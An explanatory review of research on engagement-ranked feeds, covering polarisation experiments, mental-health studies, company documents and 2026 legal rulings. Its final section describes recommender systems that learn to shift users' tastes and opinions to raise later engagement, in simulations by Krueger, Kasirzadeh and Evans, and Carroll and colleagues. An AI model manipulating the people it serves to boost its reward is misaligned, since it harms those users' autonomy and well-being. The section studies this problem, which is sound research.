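Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some political posts there. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. All participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the following week, the control groups kept that feed while the others saw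 an altered one. The study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it.

For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. They ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. The other group saw 23% more hostile posts, chosen to match their own politics, and became 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. The margins of error are wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group and 0.2 to 4.8 for the colder one), but the two changes had opposite effects of similar size, which is reassuring.

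People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and less sad while scrolling, by about five points out of 100 for anger and four for sadness. These effects had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief. Nearly three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

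This is good evidence that hostile posts in a feed affect how people feel about their political opponents. It doesn't show how many of those posts appeared because of engagement ranking, since the control group saw X's ranked feed and nobody saw a chronological one. Piccardi and colleagues think the ranking probably promotes hostile posts because political posts in general attract more engagement. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones in their data, so the ranking may have promoted political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular.

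A larger experiment suggests that the effect can last for as long as the feed stays changed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Some promoted posts likely to appeal across party lines, and one added news from a range of reliable sources. Across the five, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. The experiment had 9,386 participants, but only 3,739 answered the final survey.

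Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy between the parties or on support for political violence. The effect on their main index of polarisation was 0.027 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments could easily have missed an effect that small, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed in 2023, so the researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

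Ranking had no significant effect on affective polarisation, but it changed some people's opinions. The table compares people who stayed on the chronological feed with people who switched from it to the ranked one.

| Opinion or behaviour | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
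| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The switch moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

Taking ranking away did not have the opposite effect. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, those who changed to the chronological one had much the same opinions at the end as those who stayed. (These were different people from the ones in the table. Nobody in the study switched to ranking and then back again, so it did not directly test whether an individual's change of opinion can be reversed.)

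Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so it keeps showing those activists' posts after the user turns ranking off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

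If this is right, experiments that remove ranking for long-standing users, such as the one on Facebook and Instagram, may underestimate how ranking has affected them. But people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The accounts they followed are a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is correct.

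Experiments that pay people to leave a platform avoid this problem, because they also remove the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Cunningham is less impressed by it, because much of the reduction came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party, and the two measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly. In another experiment, during the 2020 campaign, deactivating people's Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks barely changed their political attitudes.

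### More clicks on extreme news

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*) built a small news site to find out how ranking might favour extreme material. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one, then said whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the order of the articles for later participants.

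In both versions, each click gave an article one point. The neutral version showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave an article 100 more points for a like or share, and had separate rankings for people on the left, in the centre and on the right, each based only on that group's choices.

In an earlier test with 432 people, about half of those with strong views said they would like or share an article after clicking on it, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. Suppose an article earns one point for each click and 100 for each like or share. If 100 people with strong views click on one article and 50 of them like or share it, it earns 5,100 points. If 100 moderates click on another and 35 of them like or share it, it earns 3,600. The first article moves up, and moderates then click on it more often because it is nearer the top.

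In the main experiment, which had 1,534 participants, people on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side when the site was personalised and rewarded engagement. Clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%, and the behaviour of people in the centre did not change much. The researchers also simulated the site using behaviour measured in the earlier test, and the simulation predicted the pattern of clicks well. Personalisation mattered more than the reward for engagement in the simulation, but the main experiment changed both at once, so it could not separate their effects.

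The experiment's "extreme" outlets included those that a news-rating site classed as "left" or "right", as well as those it placed on the far left or far right. Participants also had to choose a political article, whereas people on a real feed can scroll past politics. Each person made only one choice on each of four topics, so the experiment couldn't show how habits develop. It also measured clicks, not opinions. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the effect might be stronger on real platforms, which reward more kinds of engagement, but they say this still needs testing.

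### YouTube's rabbit holes

According to a popular theory, YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary videos to more and more extreme ones. Researchers cannot test this with viewing histories alone, because someone who watched ten increasingly extreme videos may have been looking for them.

In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own preferences by using programs that played videos in place of people. Each program first copied a real user's viewing history. Some programs then continued to copy the user's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the programs that followed recommendations played less partisan material than those that copied users. The difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan videos, so this evidence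 suggests that their own preferences led them to more partisan material than the recommendations would have.

Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on a site designed to resemble YouTube, and slanted the recommendations to imitate filter bubbles and rabbit holes. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on participants' policy views. But the exposure was short, and Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

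These studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations turn large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. They are less informative about the years before 2019, because YouTube changed its recommendations that year to promote fewer borderline videos. An average could also hide a strong effect on a very small number of viewers.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments on real feeds that measured affective polarisation most directly asked different questions, and this may explain much of the apparent disagreement.

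| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Feelings about the parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked, or the reverse | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts, or more | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

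The studies that found an effect on hostility selected posts by their content. A chronological feed is a less targeted change and may alter several things whose effects cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced incivility but increased political content.

The feeds also contained different amounts of hostility to remove. Uncivil content made up only about 3% of what Facebook users in the 2020 control group saw, so halving it would change one or two posts in every hundred. In Piccardi and colleagues' study of X, which required participants to have some politics in their feeds, nearly 11% of posts were hostile, and the extension moved almost ten in every hundred posts lower in the feed. The studies defined hostility differently, but the gap is large enough to matter when comparing their results.

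Longer exposure did not produce larger effects. A week of intensive filtering on X had roughly the same effect as months of the milder changes that Stray and colleagues made only on desktop computers. The owner's preferences may matter too. Gauthier and colleagues studied X after Elon Musk bought it, and warn that a platform that promoted both sides equally might not shift opinion in one direction.

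### From one user to a whole country

All these experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, so they cannot detect anything that affects both groups equally. For example, users with chronological feeds and users with ranked feeds would both have seen the more negative posts that the Polish party published after Facebook's 2018 change. Even if those posts had made both groups angrier by the same amount, the experiment would have shown no difference between them.

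Friends matter in a similar way, because people with chronological feeds in 2020 still saw posts that friends with ranked feeds had shared from them. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because less polarised people share less polarising material and partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the feeds of a whole country and leaving a similar country's feeds alone.

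Cunningham tried to allow roughly for these influences, the short length of the 2020 experiments and the small change they made to people's feeds. He guessed that the total effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. The largest effect consistent with the experiments is 0.03 standard deviations. Twenty times that would be 0.6, more than half of the roughly 1.1 standard deviations by which American affective polarisation has risen in 40 years. The true effect could also be zero, in which case the multiplied effect would be zero too.

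Evidence other than the experiments leads Cunningham to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation in America had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. It has risen in some other countries with social media and fallen in others. Americans also get a lot of partisan material from cable television and talk radio. These are good reasons to reject the idea that feeds created American hostility, but they are less useful for judging how much feeds have added since. The figures on internet use stop in 2012, six years before Facebook changed its ranking to favour comments.

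## Does engagement-driven design harm users' mental health?

Before the 2020 American election, researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram and asked them how they felt. On average, those who stayed away felt slightly better. Other studies also suggest that social media harms some users, but researchers disagree about how badly it affects teenagers. Most of the studies cannot separate the effect of engagement ranking from that of having the platform at all. American juries and European regulators have begun to reach conclusions about how companies design these products.

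### Paying people to leave

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Both groups were paid to leave for the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five.

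Before and after the study, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%.

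Some groups may have gained more. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, which fits a common worry about Instagram's effect on young women. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the differences by age and sex fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 seemed to benefit most.

Phone tracking data from some participants showed that people who left Instagram put all the time they saved into other apps, and people who left Facebook put in about three-quarters of it. So the experiment mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with a mix of TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and web browsing, and several of these also have ranked feeds. The effect might be larger if people gave up feeds altogether, or if they left at the same time as everyone else, which many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study said they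 would pay for.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the experiment, so the participants may not be typical, but the experiment is still much larger than any before it. Seven earlier experiments, each with a break of at least a week, found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, but none had more than 2,000 participants. One of them, which Allcott and others published in 2020, found that leaving Facebook helped people more if they had felt worse to begin with. The larger experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

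### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) examines what happens when a platform reaches a whole community, which an experiment on individuals cannot show. This was possible because Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. The paper matches the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with a long-running survey of students' health.

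Braghieri and colleagues compare changes in depression over time at colleges with and without Facebook. Suppose 30% of students at each of two colleges report feeling depressed. A year later, the figure is 34% at the college that has gained Facebook and 32% at the one still waiting for it. The rise at the second college suggests that depression would have risen by two points anyway, so the other two points may be due to Facebook. This inference is valid only if depression would otherwise have changed similarly at both colleges, though the study also allows for steady differences in their trends.

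They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. That is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Nobody paid these students to change their behaviour or told them they were in an experiment about Facebook, so they had less reason than Allcott's participants to give the answers a researcher might want.

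The study is evidence against social media but not against engagement ranking, because Facebook in those years was mainly a collection of student profiles. It had no feed of content, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. Braghieri and colleagues think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The effect was larger among students with more reason to feel left out, such as those who lived off campus or were not in a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

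A feed that promotes the most admired holiday photographs could make such comparisons more painful. But people can also compare themselves with others by browsing profiles, and the study cannot show how much ranking would add to the pain.

### The dispute over teenagers

People worry more about teenagers than about college students and adults. The evidence on teenagers comes largely from studies that follow them over time to see whether those who use social media more go on to have more problems. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) combined 153 such studies of digital media and young people up to the age of 18. Social media use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression and 0.11 with thoughts of self-harm and related behaviour. The link with depression was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at ages 6 to 11, and it remained when the researchers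 used only the best studies.

The psychologist Chris Ferguson dismissed these results in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, saying that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. The figure is fair, since a correlation of 0.09 accounts for about 0.8% of the variation between teenagers, but it makes the relationship sound smaller than it might be in practice. Suppose a fifth of teenagers are depressed and half are heavy users. With the same correlation, about 24% of the heavy users would be depressed, compared with 16% of the others. That difference would matter a great deal if social media caused it.

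It is harder to establish whether engagement-driven design causes harm. Amy Orben, who studies technology and mental health at Cambridge, welcomed the review but noted that children who are already struggling may spend more time on social media. Researchers can address this by adjusting for how depressed each child was at the start, but only about 21% of the results in the review did so. Teague and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.12 between depression and other digital media, a category that includes email and online homework, though this estimate was much less precise.

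Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants and compared the results with those from the experiment. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes made a harmful effect look beneficial or the reverse. The true effect on teenagers could therefore be larger or smaller than the correlations suggest.

Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that the harm is serious, and they describe their essay as the case for the prosecution. Jonathan Haidt is a social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* argued for keeping children off social media. They cite a study of nearly 11,000 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour.

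They also argue that reviews hide harm by combining different outcomes. In 2022 Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no relationship between social media use and general well-being, with a correlation of 0.01. The same review found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. This is a good point, because someone can have more friends and also be more anxious, and a parent can learn little about either from a measure that combines them. But separating the outcomes does not show whether social media use causes them.

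### Does cutting back help?

According to Haidt and Rausch, a review of 32 trials in which people limited or gave up social media found that depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. In one trial, 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25 either cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut back became less depressed and anxious and slept better.

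Other reviews are less encouraging. Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.088, not significantly different from zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he included very short breaks, which can make people irritable, and some experiments that did not involve cutting back at all. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, while longer ones made them feel better. Another review, described by PsyPost, covered breaks of one day to nearly a month and found no significant effect on pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions or satisfaction with life.

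The most recent trials had similarly disappointing results. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The limits did not improve mental health among the more than 870 participants. But most of those asked to cut back went over their limit, so it is hard to tell whether cutting back is useless or people just find it difficult.

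Participants' expectations probably explain some of the disagreement. People who give up Instagram for a study know they have done so and have probably read that Instagram is bad for them, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups leave for a week, which may partly explain why they found a smaller effect than many earlier trials.

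Haidt and Rausch calculate that even modest effects could be important across a whole population. They use a well-being scale with an average of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in the trials, would reduce this to 5%, a drop of about a third. A gain of 0.060 standard deviations, which Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, would reduce it by about a ninth. Both figures assume that severely depressed people benefit as much as everyone else.

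None of these trials settles the argument about younger teenagers. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025), the review of 32 trials, included only college students and adults, whose average age was 23. A 13-year-old may be more sensitive to what other people think and less able to stop using the platforms, but may also depend on them more for friendship.

Haidt and Rausch think social media was a substantial cause of the rise in depression among teenagers since the early 2010s, though they accept that this is harder to prove than harm to today's users. They point to four studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health, especially among young people, after fast internet arrived. But fast internet also brought video streaming and online games, so the studies don't show that social media caused all of the change.

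Heavy social media use seems likely to make some teenagers more depressed or anxious, but the average effect is probably small. The experiments on adults make it hard to attribute the whole link to unhappy people turning to their phones. We cannot tell from them how many teenagers social media harms, or how badly.

### Ranking, autoplay and endless scroll

Nearly all these studies test the effect of using a platform, or of how long people use it. Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the ranked feed, but also messages from friends, adverts and like counts on photos. If that person's mood improves, losing any of these could be the cause.

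Hours of use are also a crude measure of what a feed does. Two girls might each spend an hour a day on the same app, one laughing at videos with her friends and the other watching one video after another about extreme dieting. A study that recorded only hours would treat them the same. If the feed's ranking chose the diet videos because the second girl kept watching, its effect would depend on what she saw, and limiting her to half an hour might not help much.

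Other features could do harm mainly by increasing the time users spend on a platform. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it, and endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a user might have stopped. Lost sleep is one plausible result. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Haidt and Rausch, 45% of American teenagers said that social media reduced how much they slept. But this was their own judgement, and the question did not separate endless feeds from other uses, so some may have lost sleep to late conversations with friends instead.

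A better test would randomly assign users to versions of a platform that differ in one feature, then track their sleep and mood for several months. Piccardi and colleagues came close to this with an experiment on how X ranks posts, but moving hostile political posts down the feed seemed to affect adults' anger and sadness only briefly. Teenagers may react more strongly to other kinds of post.

Platforms are well placed to run such tests because they already compare versions of their feeds on random groups of users. They would need to measure how those users feel as well as what they click on.

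### What the companies knew

Documents from lawsuits and whistleblowers show that Meta did some research of this sort. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the measurement company Nielsen had a random group of people stop using Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Haidt and Rausch report that Meta then called off further work, dismissing the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee warned that keeping the results quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done.

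Meta's objection was reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. The same objection applies to most published trials. Meta should have responded by running a better study, perhaps with a comparison group that also left Facebook for a short time, instead of stopping.

Meta also asked young users directly. In one internal study across six countries, a third of teenage girls said Instagram had harmed their body image, while 22% said it had helped. In a survey of more than 50,000 Instagram users, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of users overall. In another survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Such advances are bad in themselves, so counting them as a harm does not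 depend on disputed statistics about mood.

Other documents concern what Meta was trying to increase. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was told in an internal email that the "overall goal remains total teen time spent". A senior data scientist at Meta worried that trying to increase the number of visits gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive "without providing much more value". Kleinberg and colleagues described the same problem with their example of a bowl of crisps.

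TikTok's documents connect heavy use to ranking more directly. One executive said children watched TikTok because its algorithm was "really good", and that the company needed to think about how this might affect sleep, eating and looking other people in the eye. Every participant in TikTok's research said managing their time was especially difficult on TikTok compared with other social media.

Many of these quotations come from documents filed by lawyers suing the companies, who naturally picked the most damaging ones. An employee who calls Instagram a drug in a chat with a colleague may be exaggerating, and users can be wrong about why they feel bad. The documents are therefore weak evidence of how much harm the products cause, but much better evidence that people at these companies took the possibility of harm seriously and that Meta treated teenagers' time as a goal in its own right.

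Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said publicly that the research shows a correlation between social media and poor mental health, but not that social media is the cause. Before the US Senate, he cited a National Academies of Sciences report that prominently used Hancock and colleagues' review. Braghieri's study and the experiments make his claim hard to accept for social media as a whole, but it is more plausible for the research on teenagers, most of which is not experimental.

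### Verdicts, a settlement and preliminary findings

Courts and regulators took several steps in 2026, which differ in how much they establish.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Type of decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | European Commission objects to TikTok's addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| March | Los Angeles jury holds Meta and YouTube liable and awards $6 million | Jury verdict, under appeal |
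| March | New Mexico jury finds against Meta | Jury verdict |
| July | European Commission objects to the design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
| August | Meta agrees to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion | Settlement |
| November | European Commission objects to "rabbit holes" on TikTok | Preliminary finding |

The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman. A jury in a civil case decides whether the claim is more likely true than not, using evidence about the people involved as well as expert opinion. The jury could reasonably conclude that an app harmed her even if the average effect on young people is small, just as a medicine that is safe for most patients can injure one of them, so the verdict is weak evidence about the average teenager. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and the case went to appeal in July.

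On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories to settle claims that its platforms were addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The settlement came about a week after lawyers for the states made their opening arguments in a federal court in Oakland, California. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge pressed the lawyers on the details but approved the deal with 29 of the states the same day.

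The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether the states were right. The size of the payment suggests that Meta thought it might lose badly, but a company may also settle to avoid years of legal costs and the publication of more internal documents.

Lecher (2026) explains in *Meta to pay $17 billion* that Meta also agreed to limit likes for teenagers and the time they spend on its platforms. The trials in Dolan's article are not encouraging about time limits, but those limits were instructions that people could ignore. A limit built into the app might be harder to get round. If Meta introduces the changes at different times for different users, researchers could study them the way Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's arrival, although they would need to separate the effect of fewer likes from that of less time.

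The European cases deal most directly with design. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to users' well-being. The Commission's preliminary findings about TikTok in February covered endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Such findings explain why the Commission suspects a breach, and the company can reply before a final decision. Because the legal question is whether the company did enough about a foreseeable risk, the Commission can find a breach without proving that autoplay has made anyone ill.

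### Do such verdicts punish speech?

In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), Ferguson argued that the American verdicts had no good scientific basis and might be an "end-run around the First Amendment", which protects free speech in the United States. He worries that the government could use lawsuits over design to control what people read online, which it could not do openly.

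This is more convincing for some features than for others. Turning off autoplay leaves every video available, so it is hard to see what speech it suppresses. Ranking is a harder case because a platform that decides which posts come first is deciding which speech to promote. A platform that fears being sued over posts about eating disorders might hide all of them, including those by people describing their recovery. In the Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite on sleep, 52% of teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported in difficult times.

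An award of damages makes this problem worse if it leaves a company unsure which version of the feed would have been acceptable. A cautious company may then remove more than the law requires. The limits in Meta's settlement are clearer because they apply to likes and time, regardless of a post's content.

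## How closely does a feed resemble a paperclip maximiser?

People who compare the two often mean only that both pursue a narrow objective and ignore everything else. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a stronger claim. He argues that software rewarded for clicks can do better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, instead of only finding posts they already like. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software gains by making users more extreme, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the results. On this account, a feed changes people's tastes to raise its score, much as a paperclip maximiser rearranges matter to make more paperclips.

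Russell was more careful about the evidence in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). He said the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that outsiders could not get the data that would show what was happening.

### Looking more than one click ahead

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the gardening videos in her feed and 20% of the angry political ones, but after ten political videos she starts to like them more and clicks on 60%. Software that picks the video most likely to get the next click will always show her gardening, and she will click 12 times over 30 videos. Software rewarded for total clicks over all 30 would do better to show her politics, which gets 2 clicks from the first ten videos and 12 from the other 20, for a total of 14. Politics gets more clicks than gardening only if the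 software counts more than 20 videos.

AI researchers call a system myopic if it is optimised only for the immediate reward. A myopic feed can still change people's tastes by accident. If a user happened to click on a few political videos, the feed would show her more of them, and she might grow to like them. But the feed has no incentive to give up clicks now to change what she clicks on later. Reinforcement learning with a reward that covers a long period creates that incentive, because later clicks count in favour of the earlier recommendations.

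Extreme posts in a feed are therefore weak evidence for Russell's claim. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) doubted that the claim described current systems. Changing people is hard, and probably gains much less than showing them what they already like. In the example above, if the ten political videos raised the user's click rate to only 41%, the software would have to count more than 210 videos to come out ahead. Another contributor suggested a simpler explanation. Extreme political posts get clicks straight away, so even a myopic feed would promote them.

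### Can a short-sighted system learn to plan?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a system myopic may not be enough. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two actions. One, "cooperate", lowered its current reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. A program that counts only the current reward should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

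The researchers then trained groups of programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. A program that had been cooperating was earning higher rewards from its earlier cooperation when the researchers compared scores, so it was more likely to be copied.

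Krueger and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated news site. Whenever the software put an article at the top, the reader became more interested in its topic, and the reader's interest in the article affected how likely they were to come back. Copying the best-performing programs improved click predictions, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. A single type of reader typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. But among programs with less than 60% accuracy, copying led to smaller changes than ordinary training did, so only fairly good predictors seemed able to benefit from changing their readers.

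Platforms' A/B tests could have a similar effect. If a test runs long enough for people's habits to change, the company may choose a version because of those changes, even if the ranking software only predicts the next reaction. A myopic formula is therefore not enough to rule out the problem.

### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say a system engages in user tampering when it manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They trained a program to recommend 30 articles to each of five simulated users, choosing each article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely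 to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan.

With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half, left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Under the rule, it could not polarise the centrist, so it mostly recommended what that user already liked.

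A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first ten rounds, then keeping to whichever source had done best. So tampering gained little even in a setting that made it easy, yet the program learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it. A platform might lose very little engagement by avoiding such a strategy, but it would first have to notice that its system had learned one.

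In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues looked for a way to predict how recommendations change what users want. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to infer users' tastes from their choices and estimate how those tastes would change under a different recommender.

They tested it on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. The users began with similar tastes, but the researchers made users with certain other tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table gives the average total engagement and how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

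| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes to match what it showed them. The items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced engagement by about 30%.

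The model that estimated these effects ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it scored the manipulative ones too highly. It gave one long-term recommender a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36. A company relying on such estimates could pick the safer of two systems and still underestimate the harm that system caused.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a different problem, in which designers misjudge how quickly people become attached to what they watch. Each item is a number, and after each one the user asks for the next to be higher or lower. The user's taste at any moment mixes an original taste of 0.2 with everything seen so far:

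taste after *t* items = (α × 0.2 + sum of items seen) / (α + t)

The original taste carries as much weight as α items, so when α is small, viewing habits soon outweigh it. The designers believe α is 50, but it is 5. They try 100,000 versions of the software, which differ in how far they move after each answer. Across these versions, predicted and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest predicted score, 61,099, has a real score of only 986, while another version would have scored 56,539.

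This software follows the user's answers, so it isn't tampering with anyone. It fails because the designers tested it on people who change more slowly than real users do. The score also measures how well items match the user's current taste, so someone would count as satisfied even if the software had led them far from their original taste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example should not count as compelling evidence that such failures happen in practice.

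In all these simulations, tastes change because the researchers wrote rules that make them change. The experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce systems that find and exploit such rules, but they cannot show whether real people's tastes change as easily.

### What do deployed feeds do?

Most platforms do not publish enough to show how far into the future their software optimises. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to the post it is ranking, so it is myopic in this sense. A contributor to zdgroff's discussion found that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for notifications.

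*RecoMind* (2025) describes a test in which a video platform tried reinforcement learning on 40 million users and compared it with software that considered only the next step. With reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. But the reward covered a single session, which leaves little time to change someone's politics.

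The Chinese video company Kuaishou has worked on longer-term objectives. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed. Daily time in the app rose by 0.083%, or about three seconds for someone who uses it for an hour a day. Weekly retention, a measure of how many users come back, rose by 0.021%. *SaFRO* (2026), which concerns Kuaishou's video search, includes methods that aim at retention among the standard points of comparison. The researchers could not observe long-term retention in old data, so they used a simulator that predicted whether each user would return the next day.

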